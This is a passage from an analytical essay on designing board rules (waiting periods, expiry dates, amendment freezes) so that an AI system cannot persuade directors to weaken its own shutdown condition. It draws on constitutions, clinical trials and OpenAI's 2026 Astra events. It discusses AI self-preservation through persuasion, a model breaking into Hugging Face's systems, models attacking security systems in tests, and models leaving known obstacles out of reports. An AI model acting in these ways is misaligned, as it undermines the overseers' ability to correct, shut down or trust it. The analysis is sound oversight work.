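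A waiting period helps only if the directors vote at the end of it. In many cases the board votes first and the change takes effect 90 days later, so a director who has second thoughts must propose a motion to stop it and find the votes. In the earlier example, the system persuades each of five independent directors with probability 0.4. Suppose half of those it persuades change their minds during the wait. If the deciding vote comes at the end, each director votes yes with probability 0.2. The chance of at least three yes votes then falls from 32 per cent to 6, and the chance of at least four falls from 9 per cent to less than 1. If the only vote is on the first day, the chances stay at 32 and 9 per cent, however many directors regret it.

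### Contact during the wait

The hospital system can still talk to directors during the 90-day waiting period. If it talks again to the director at 45 on the evening before the vote, and the second conversation is as persuasive as the first, that director goes into the meeting at about 57.9 and the waiting period has had no effect.

Regular contact could be worse than a single late conversation. Suppose the system speaks to the director once a month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. Just before each conversation the remaining effect *x* would settle where

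*x* = 0.4 (*x* + 12.9), which gives *x* = 8.6.

The director's support would then never drop below 53.6 in the long run, and the board could pick any day for the vote. Repeated conversations may add up much less neatly, because someone who has already heard the arguments has less to learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues call this an open question. Data for a first answer may already exist, because *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which 770 Italians discussed the same topic with an AI model in each of four weeks.

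A company can forbid the reviewed system to raise the proposal with directors during the wait, but the directors will still hear about it in other ways. Ward managers who use the system will write to them, and the directors' AI office assistants may run on the same model. It is also hard to tell when an influence has ended. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of a health chatbot, patients could use the chatbot only until their visit to the doctor, yet its effect on diagnostic testing was still visible three to six months later. Either the effect of that single exposure had lasted, or the patients had kept consulting other AI tools on their own.

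If the board needs to hear from the system, it can ask for one written statement at the start of the wait. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, further than a 200-word message from the same model. A short statement also gives the directors' advisers a fixed text to check, and the weeks that follow leave time for its effect to fade. The company should be strictest about the last month before the vote, when the effect of a conversation has the least time to fade.

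### What else a delay offers

If no amendment can take effect for 90 days, an amendment can't cancel a shutdown that the example rule requires within 24 hours, even if all five directors want it to. This is the surest benefit of a waiting period, and it doesn't depend on psychology. A system trying to get the rule weakened would have to argue for that months ahead, when there may be no confirmed cases against the system and the directors have no reason to hurry.

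Delay also gives people time to gather facts. An outside review may establish whether the software dropped the two log entries by accident, or reviewers may find a fourth case that makes the argument about the first three seem irrelevant. Someone can call the two hospitals that, according to the system, tried a threshold of five without trouble. Such checks help against false factual claims, which may stay persuasive if people only wait.

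A waiting period also lets outsiders object, if they know about the proposal. None of the three amendment clauses compared earlier guarantees notice before a change takes effect. If a company waited 90 days in private, the effect of the persuasion would have time to fade, but outsiders could not criticize the proposal. Their criticism is probably worth more than the delay itself. For example, a surgeon who reads that stopping the system would now take five hidden errors may remember a hidden error that nearly killed a patient and that the directors would not otherwise have heard about.

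The system's supporters can also use the 90 days, and may organise a petition. A petition is at least public, so directors can ask who wrote it.

### Two votes with an election in between

Several constitutions go further than a waiting period by requiring a newly elected parliament to confirm an amendment. The Nordic countries have close variants of this procedure.

| Country | Before the election | After the election |
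|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Parliament passes the amendment | The new parliament passes it unaltered, and voters approve it in a referendum |
| Sweden | Parliament adopts the text, which must normally have reached the chamber at least nine months before the election | The new parliament adopts identical wording |
| Finland | A simple majority adopts the text and leaves it pending | A two-thirds majority adopts it without material change |
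| Norway | Members put the text forward in the first three years of a four-year term, without a vote | A two-thirds majority adopts it |
| Iceland | Parliament passes the text and must then dissolve | The new parliament passes it unchanged |

With a cooling-off period, the same people vote twice, whereas an election between the votes can replace them. A persuader that has won over one parliament then has to start again with members it may never have met. It matters less whether the effect of the persuasion fades, because the new members were not part of the earlier conversation.

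The protection is weaker than it looks. Voters seldom choose a parliament because of an obscure amendment. Many members are re-elected, and the same party leaders may tell them how to vote. The problem is worse in a company, because shareholders usually elect directors from a list that the existing board has drawn up. Even after an annual meeting, the same five people would often cast the second vote. A company that wanted the benefit of an election could give the second vote to people who took no part in the first, such as the hospital's medical committee.

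Two details of these procedures apply to shutdown rules better than the election does. First, most of the procedures require the second vote to be on the same wording as the first. Without that requirement, a system could wait until the last day and offer a "compromise" threshold of four, which nobody would have had 90 days to examine. Second, Norway holds no first vote. Members publish a proposal and parliament decides on it after the election, so nobody has to defend a vote cast years before. A board may therefore do better with a published notice and a single vote at the end of the wait than with two votes.

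### Which text comes back

When an amendment has an expiry date, its supporters must find the votes to keep it, instead of its opponents having to find the votes to repeal it. Suppose the board has raised the threshold to five with the required four votes, and a year later each director is as likely to oppose the change as to support it. If three votes can restore the old threshold, the board will restore it half the time, and only if somebody brings a motion. If the amendment lapses unless four directors vote to keep it, it survives only 19 per cent of the time. The old threshold then returns without a motion, even if the meeting is cancelled.

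This holds only because the rule reverts to the stricter text. If the company put an expiry date on the shutdown condition itself, the system could escape the rule by keeping three directors undecided for long enough. Similarly, if the board tightened the rule by lowering the threshold to two cases after patients had been hurt, and that change expired in a year, the rule would weaken without the system doing anything. A company would therefore do better to put expiry dates only on amendments that loosen the condition.

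Amendments that build on one another cause a subtler problem when one of them expires. For example, in May the board raises the shutdown threshold from three cases to five for a year. In November it extends the period for counting cases from 30 days to 60. When the first change expires, the rule requires a shutdown after three cases in 60 days, which is stricter than any version the directors approved. An officer would be tempted to interpret it loosely. The simplest fix is for each amendment to include the full text that will apply when it expires.

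The rule that returns when an amendment expires also has to be one that people can accept. If it would shut down a useful system every other month, the directors will renew the amendment every year without reading it, to keep the old rule from returning.

### Surveillance powers and tax cuts

The United States has put expiry dates on some of its most disputed laws, and AI had no part in what became of them.

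Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. This looks like a textbook use of an expiry date, since legislators who knew they were acting in a hurry arranged to review the provisions when they were calmer. When they did so in March 2006, they made fourteen permanent. Of the other two, one let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone without a new order for each, and the other let them demand business records. Congress gave these two a new expiry date, then extended them four times between December 2009 and May 2011.

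In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the business-records provision to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public had not known this during any of the renewals. The provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ordered an end to the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020 but continued to apply to investigations begun before that date.

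The expiry date did some good here, because the government needed a new law in 2015 and the reformers could demand changes in return. But it took a leak to give them something to bargain about, since repeated renewal votes had not exposed how officials were using the power. A board that renewed a threshold of five each May based on the company's own summary might learn as little. Copying the saving clause for old investigations would also be risky. If a lapsed amendment still covered any system already in service when the amendment passed, the hospital system would keep its threshold of five for as long as it ran.

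The tax cuts of 2001 had an expiry date for a different reason. Senate rules make it hard for a bill passed under a special budget procedure to add to the deficit beyond a set period, so Congress made the bill easier to pass by setting the cuts to end after 2010. It later extended them for two years, and in January 2013 it made them permanent for all but the highest earners. Most of the 2017 cuts for individuals were likewise due to end after 2025, and a law of July 2025 made most of them permanent. Letting the cuts lapse would have raised taxes for most households at once, and few politicians wanted to be responsible for that.

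This could happen to a shutdown condition too. A hesitant director will find it easier to vote for a weaker rule "just for a year". In the earlier figures, a board that needs four votes passes a weaker rule 9 per cent of the time. Suppose that an expiry date doubles this to 18 per cent, and that the board then renews the change each year with probability *r*. Over five years, the expected time under the weaker rule is

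0.18 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴) years,

compared with 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 years for a permanent change. If the board renews half the time, the result is 0.35 years and the sunset helps. If it renews 80 per cent of the time, the result is 0.61 and the company would have been safer without one. The break-even point is a renewal rate of about 64 per cent. A sunset is therefore useful to boards that sometimes refuse a renewal, and a board that never has should not take comfort from it.

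Some laws do end on schedule. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic rifles, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Its opponents only had to prevent a vote to renew it. People who favour the strict shutdown rule have the same advantage when a weaker condition is about to expire.

### Objections to waiting and expiring

Each renewal gives the system another opportunity to persuade the board, but the system has to succeed every time to keep the change, whereas a permanent change would require only one success. The greater danger is that renewals become easier. After a year with a threshold of five, the system can point out that nothing went wrong, just as each shuttle that came back became an argument for the next waiver. But there may have been fewer shutdowns only because the rule required fewer. Before a renewal, the reviewers should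 list the times the old threshold would have stopped the system and what they later learned about each case.

The restored rule may be out of date. Suppose the old text refers to the "daily error summary", which the hospital has since replaced with a live dashboard. When the amendment lapses, the officer has to enforce a rule about a document that no longer exists. Someone should test the old text some months before it takes effect again. The board can then correct the reference in a separate change that leaves the threshold at three.

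Urgent repairs are harder to deal with. In the earlier example of ambiguous log entries, an honest system had about an 8 per cent chance a month of a needless shutdown. Over the 90 days the board must wait to correct the definition, that chance adds up to about 22 per cent. The harm is limited because the shutdown ends when the outside review does, even if the board has not yet amended anything. But a hospital could still lose its scheduling system for weeks over a fault that everyone had recognised.

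Finland's constitution lets parliament skip the election if five-sixths of the votes cast declare an amendment urgent. On a board of five, that threshold requires all five votes. Unanimity is weak protection if the directors rely on the same briefing, and a persuasive system would describe every repair as urgent. It is safer to leave the rule alone and let the officer grant a short exception for the specific fault, though the exception doesn't fully cover a 90-day wait. A company that can't accept the remaining risk should shorten the wait to about a month, by which time more than half the persuasive effect would have faded in the studies of political opinions.

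### A timetable for the example rule

The two devices fit together if each renewal goes through the same wait as the original change. Suppose a director wants to raise the threshold in the example rule from three cases to five, and the company requires four votes for any change that loosens the condition. (Changes that tighten it need three votes and take effect at once.)

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
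| 11 January 2027 | The director files the new text, the reasons for it and the text that will return when it expires. The company publishes all three that day, with a single written statement from the system if the board has asked for one. Nobody votes. |
| 10 February | Reviewers publish the past year's cases with the result under each threshold. |
| 12 March | Outside comments close. For the next month, directors accept no new material from the system or from the proposal's supporters. |
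| 12 April | The board votes on the text exactly as filed. With fewer than four votes in favour, the proposal fails. |
| 12 May | The new threshold takes effect. If reviewers confirm a third case before this date, the old rule applies and the system goes off. |
| 10 January 2028 | Last day to file for renewal. The reviewers' report, the comments and the quiet month follow as before. |
| 10 April 2028 | The board votes on renewal, again by four votes out of five. |
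| 12 May 2028 | Without a renewal, the threshold returns to three for every system, including those that entered service in the meantime. |

If the hospital system had persuaded the director at 45 on the day of filing, the vote would come 13 weeks later. No study cited here measured support for a disputed policy after exactly 13 weeks. Based on the figures for one month and ten months, the director would be between 50.2 and 46.9 by then, probably just on the side of voting no.

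These dates may not suit every company. A firm that retrains its system every three weeks would be voting in April on evidence about a system that had changed four times since January. It might prefer a shorter wait and a fresh report before the vote. Allowing a renewal every year may also be too lenient. The company could allow one renewal and also require the medical committee's consent for any after that, so that a threshold of five could not become permanent through repeated renewals, as the surveillance powers did.

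Whatever the dates, a change to the timetable must go through the same wait as a change to the threshold. Otherwise, four directors could abolish the wait one day and raise the threshold the next. The wait is also least effective against a patient system, such as one that expects to be in service for five years and can file its arguments early, behave well through every quiet month, and try again each January.

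## Barring rule changes while the system is running

A waiting period runs for a fixed time, whereas an amendment freeze lasts as long as the system does: while the reviewed system is running, nobody may change its shutdown condition. The company could add this to the example rule:

> While the reviewed system is running, the board may not change the shutdown condition, this sentence, or the rules on who may change either.

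The ban on rule changes also applies to itself, so three directors can't delete it and then change the other rules. Even if the hospital's AI system convinced all five directors that three cases are too few to require a shutdown, the threshold would stay at three while the system was running. But someone has to decide what "running" and "change" mean, and a system that can't get the rules amended has a reason to argue about those definitions.

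### What counts as running

Suppose engineers pause the hospital system at six, the board raises the threshold to five at seven, and the system is back at work by eight. It was not running when the directors voted. OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If every pause lifted the freeze, the company could amend the rules by giving up an hour or two of service. A paused copy should therefore count as running until the company retires it or has kept it off for a fixed time, say 90 days, because most hospitals would not go that long without their scheduling system to win a vote.

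Successor systems raise the same problem more slowly, because the freeze would end each time the system was retrained unless the rule counted any system doing the same job as the same system. But the hospital will always need to schedule operations, so a freeze defined this way could last as long as the hospital does.

The freeze is harder to apply to other products built on the same model. The directors' office assistant may run on the same model as the hospital system, and it can argue for a weaker rule while the hospital system is off. But if the freeze covered every product built on that model, the board could not amend its rule until customers everywhere had stopped using the model. A more practical clause would not count the use of those products as the system "running", but would forbid the directors to use them when working on an amendment.

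A ban on rule changes can define "change" too narrowly or too broadly. If it covers only the rule's text, the company can still halve the number of reviewers or rewrite the officer's guidance on what "hiding" means. If it covers everything that affects the result, the company can't repair its logging software. A reasonable middle course is to freeze the text, the written guidance and the list of people who hold powers over the rule.

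### Weaker versions

A company could instead let the board amend the rule freely but never apply the changes to the system under review. The hospital system would keep its original threshold, while a new system for booking ambulances could have a better one. Or the company could bar only changes that loosen the condition, which is stricter than requiring more votes to loosen it than to tighten it.

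| | Can the reviewed system gain from a looser text? | Can the board tighten the rule for it? | Can the board repair the rule for other systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete freeze | No | No | No |
| Freeze on loosening | No | Yes | Only by tightening |
| Changes never apply to the reviewed system | Only indirectly | No | Yes |

The indirect gain in the last row comes from how safety officers interpret the old text. Suppose the board decides that, for new systems, a software fault does not count as hiding an error. The old text, which still governs the hospital system, does not address this. A safety officer who has just read the board's reasons will probably apply them to the hospital system too, and could defend this as consistency. The board can reduce the risk by stating that its amendment should not guide how officers read the older text, but officers may find it hard to give the same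 word two meanings.

The version that exempts the reviewed system is also of little use to a company that runs only one system, because any rules the board adopts would apply only to systems that do not exist yet. A freeze on loosening the rules seems better for such a company, since the board could still tighten them, which it may need to do urgently.

### Constitutions that stop amendments in an emergency

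Belgium's constitution forbids parliament to start or continue a constitutional revision in wartime, or when its two chambers cannot meet freely on Belgian territory. Spain's constitution forbids starting one in wartime or during a declared state of alarm, exception or siege. France adopted a similar ban in response to a vote in July 1940. With much of the country under German occupation, the National Assembly met at Vichy and voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain draw up a new constitution. The constitution of 1946 then barred any revision while foreign forces occupied French territory, and the present one bars it while the country's territorial integrity is in danger.

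Clauses that bar constitutional amendments during an emergency exist partly because frightened or coerced legislators make poor decisions about permanent rules, and partly because a government holding emergency powers could use them to make itself permanent. A company's board doesn't face soldiers, but it can also be frightened, for example if it hears of a third confirmed case on Monday and has to give up its scheduling system by Tuesday. It may also depend on that system to predict what will happen on Tuesday.

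The comparison is weaker on duration, because an emergency is supposed to end while a useful AI system is supposed to keep running. Even emergencies can last for months. During the pandemic, Spain was under a nationwide state of alarm from 14 March to 21 June 2020 and again from 25 October 2020 to 9 May 2021, so parliament could not have opened a constitutional reform on 295 days of those fourteen months.

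A freeze closer to the constitutional model would begin with the first confirmed case and end when no case remained within the 30-day count. It would be shorter than a freeze for the system's whole life, but an imperfect log could still keep it in force most of the time. In the earlier invented example, an honest hospital system leaves one ambiguous log entry a month on average, and each counts as a case. The chance that at least one such entry falls within the last 30 days is 1 − e^(−1), so the freeze would apply about 63 per cent of the time. Halving the number of ambiguous entries would reduce this to about 39 per cent.

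Under the Belgian clause, a freeze also halts proposals already under way. In the previous section's timetable, a change takes effect 121 days after filing, and with one ambiguous entry a month, the chance of getting through that period without a case is less than 2 per cent. The Spanish clause would let a filed proposal continue, so a system that expected trouble could make sure that somebody had filed one early.

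### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a new drug or to a placebo or older treatment, and "blinding" keeps patients, doctors and the drug's maker from knowing who got which. A committee of outside experts periodically reviews the unblinded results and may recommend ending the trial early under a stopping rule, which the researchers write into the protocol before the first review.

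Suppose the drug does nothing, and the committee looks at the results five times. Each time it declares a difference if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Over the five looks, the chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist is about 14 per cent. Statisticians correct for this by using a threshold stricter than 5 per cent at each look, which brings the total back to 5 per cent. The correction fails if anybody can change the thresholds after seeing the data. The drug's maker could see a lucky result at the third look, add a rule to stop there, and report success for a useless drug.

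European, Japanese and American regulators agreed on a guideline for trial statistics in 1998. Under it, researchers should settle the stopping rule before the first interim analysis, and the staff who run the trial should stay blind to interim results, because knowing them might change how they run it. In effect, the people who can rewrite the protocol don't know how the trial is going.

A company could copy this separation instead of banning amendments. If the directors do not know how many cases the hospital system has, they cannot choose a threshold just above its count. The reviewers and the officer would hold the tally, and the board would test proposed wording on past cases pooled from several systems, with the names removed. The board could then also repair a faulty rule at any time. However, this works only if the company has several systems. Directors of a company with one system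 would recognise every case, and they would read about the injured patient in the newspaper.

Clinical trials allow some rule changes while they are running, and are more lenient about exceptions to a rule. Researchers may amend a protocol for reasons outside the trial, such as another study's results, if the people proposing the change have not seen the trial's data. Monitoring committees usually treat a stopping rule as a guideline, and may recommend continuing after the results have crossed the stopping threshold because they see other grounds for caution.

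### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026, Astra, a model OpenAI was developing, seemed to be reaching the top danger level in the company's own rules, and OpenAI decided to rewrite the rules. An amendment freeze is meant for this situation. Nothing suggests that Astra had any part in the decision, and the rules concern the safeguards a model needs rather than the conditions for shutting it down.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work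 on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring safeguards in training and deployment together and to suit more capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI also had reasons for a rewrite that were unrelated to leniency. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not been monitoring that model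 because the company had underestimated it.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and stated that its safeguards were good enough for release. The case for release relied partly on a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra in stages from 3 September, starting with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The release began 27 days after the first announcement.

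The revised framework seems not to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's list of safety news, *Safety*, shows none between 7 October and 9 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI was still using the old framework's levels on 17 November, when it rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level down, for the ability to improve AI systems. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell yet whether the rewrite will loosen or tighten the rules.

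A freeze on the framework's text would not have delayed Astra, because OpenAI didn't need to change the text, only to interpret it. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judges whether they do. Its leadership may accept or reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers.

A complete freeze could have done harm, though. On 7 August OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. Earlier rules had required it only in certain training and testing. The new requirement was an operating rule outside the framework, so a freeze on the framework alone would have allowed it. But if the freeze had covered operating rules too, or if OpenAI had wanted to write the requirement into the framework, it would have had to wait until Astra stopped running. That might never have happened, because GPT-6.2 Astra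 followed within eleven weeks.

The new monitoring contains something close to a small shutdown condition. When it raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they are still in doubt, the condition counts as met and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses, so the company will have a financial reason to relax it one day. It could loosen the rule by changing one word, "conclusively", to "probably". A freeze on loosening should block that kind of edit while still letting OpenAI shorten the 30 minutes to ten.

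### A system that is always in use

The most obvious objection to a freeze is that the hospital system runs every day, so the board could never amend the rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls that framework a "living document", and a company that has to learn as it goes has good reason to want rules it can revise.

The objection is less damaging for a rule that is too strict than for one that is too lax. If the example rule wrongly counts software bugs as concealment, it will sooner or later switch the system off for a bug. The board can then correct the definition during the outside review, while the system is not running, so each drafting error causes one needless shutdown. The 90-day requirement for pauses need not apply here, since the company did not choose the date. A rule that is too lax never switches the system off, so the board never gets this opportunity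 to correct it. This is the best reason for leaving the board free to tighten the rule at any time.

Barring changes while the system is running means that directors can change the rules only after a shutdown, when they are most eager to weaken the rule that has just deprived them of a system they need. The company can address this by applying any repair to a rule only to findings made after the restart. The outside review would still decide on the restart under the old text, even if the old text was silly.

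A freeze also preserves whatever the board adopted before it began. Suppose the hospital's earlier scheduling system, or an assistant built on the same model, helped to draft the first version of the rule and defined a case as a "distinct root cause". That definition will remain after the directors' enthusiasm for the argument behind it fades over the following months. If the board may not change the text while the new system runs, it cannot correct the AI's wording. A board that can still tighten the rule could fix this if somebody notices. It would be better to put the first text through the same notice period and outside comment as any later change.

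People who depend on the system, such as ward managers, can still plead for it during a freeze on rule changes. A director who truthfully tells them that the board has no power to help will probably send them to the safety officer, who does have that power.

### Switching the system off before any amendment

A stricter proposal would let the board loosen the condition only after switching the system off, and would require the system to stay off until the new text takes effect. The hospital would have to do without its schedules during that time, a burden that a persuasive system can't easily reduce because it doesn't depend on what the directors believe. The system also couldn't speak to a wavering director on the evening before the vote.

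Switching a system off is technically manageable, and OpenAI did something like it after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of workload to decide whether it could safely resume. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for a stricter environment. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. In both cases the company was tightening its rules, and the stopped work gave engineers a reason to finish the new safeguards quickly.

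When the board is considering loosening a rule, the same pressure is harmful because it pushes the directors to approve the change. Every day that the system is off, surgeons lose operating time and ward managers complain. This ends as soon as the directors vote yes, so the outage could do more to persuade them than the system did.

Timing is the other difficulty. If the hospital shut the system down only on the day of the vote, about 40 per cent of the effect of the directors' conversations with the system in the previous month would remain, by the earlier figures. To let it fade, the hospital would have to do without the system for the full 13 weeks between filing and the vote. A company that can manage that could probably do without the system altogether. For a system that writes advertisements, switching it off first may be a sensible condition for weakening the rule. For the hospital,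 it seems better to change the rule only during shutdowns that the rule itself orders.

### Whether to hear the reviewed system

Barring rule changes while the system is running limits what it can gain by arguing, but doesn't settle whether reviewers should listen to it. Its account of a problem might keep them from shutting down a hospital's scheduling over a software bug, but they would have to judge whether that account was true or misleading.

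One result from Hackenburg and colleagues seems to offer a compromise. They gave 43 of their elite debaters eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they moved people by 9.7 points, more than any other human group, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. The researchers then limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of 294 words almost at once. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

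A short written statement may still be unsafe, because an AI that only matches the coached debaters moves people by nearly 10 points, more than enough to carry a director from 45 to 50. The slowed AI could answer each person's doubts over about six exchanges, which a single statement can't do. But a system writing one statement can take as long as it likes, so the limit on speed has no equivalent. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

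The 2025 comparison of GPT-4o's conversations with its 200-word messages gives more direct evidence. It implies that a message alone moved people by about 7 points. A director who starts at 45 would be at 52 after reading it and vote yes that day. If the effect of a message fades as the effect of a conversation does, the director would be below 48 a month later and vote no. A short statement therefore looks much safer if directors wait before voting. None of these participants was judging an AI system's statement about its own shutdown.

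Limits on length may also restrict the wrong thing, because the number of checkable claims is what predicted persuasion. The slowed AI made only about 12 in a conversation, but it averaged one every 29 words, compared with one every 52 for the unrestricted AI. At the slowed AI's rate, a 200-word statement would hold about seven claims. A company would do better to allow three claims, each with the record that would prove it, and let the system use as many words as it needs.

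Checking claims does not reveal what the system has left out. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart were more likely than the first Astra to leave obstacles they knew about out of reports on their work. Reviewers' fixed list of questions should therefore include whether the system knows of any error that is not in the log.

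The hospital system may know better than anyone why an entry is missing, but it has no special knowledge of whether the right threshold is three cases or five. The reviewers could let it explain the facts of each case, and the board could refuse its comments on amendments. The board would lose some useful comments on drafting, and the system would also have a reason to persuade the reviewers, but an explanation that cites a particular line of a log is easier to test than an argument about what the rule ought to be.

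The remaining argument for a hearing is that nobody can rule out that some AI systems have interests that count, and people who hold power over someone usually owe that person a chance to speak before a serious decision. Anthropic treats the question of AI interests as open. In its constitution for Claude, it commits to seeking the model's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. It also asks Claude to express disagreement through legitimate channels and not to undermine people's ability to shut it down. By contrast, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told models not to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

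In November 2025 Anthropic promised to interview each publicly released model before retiring it, record any preferences it expressed about future models, and keep its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It did not promise to act on the preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic did both. A model's statements have therefore already changed how a company retires models, although the company had invited those statements and they did not keep the model in service.

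Anthropic's procedure shows that a company can hear a model without giving it a say in the outcome. If the hospital system has interests, the company could take its statement after the shutdown, when it can no longer affect the decision, and give it to the outside reviewers along with the logs. Keeping the weights would make the shutdown reversible, which probably protects any interest in continuing better than a hearing beforehand would. This arrangement is preferable partly because a system whose real aim was to stay in service would gain less from it than from an hour with the safety officer, though for the same reason an honest system might think the hearing came too late.
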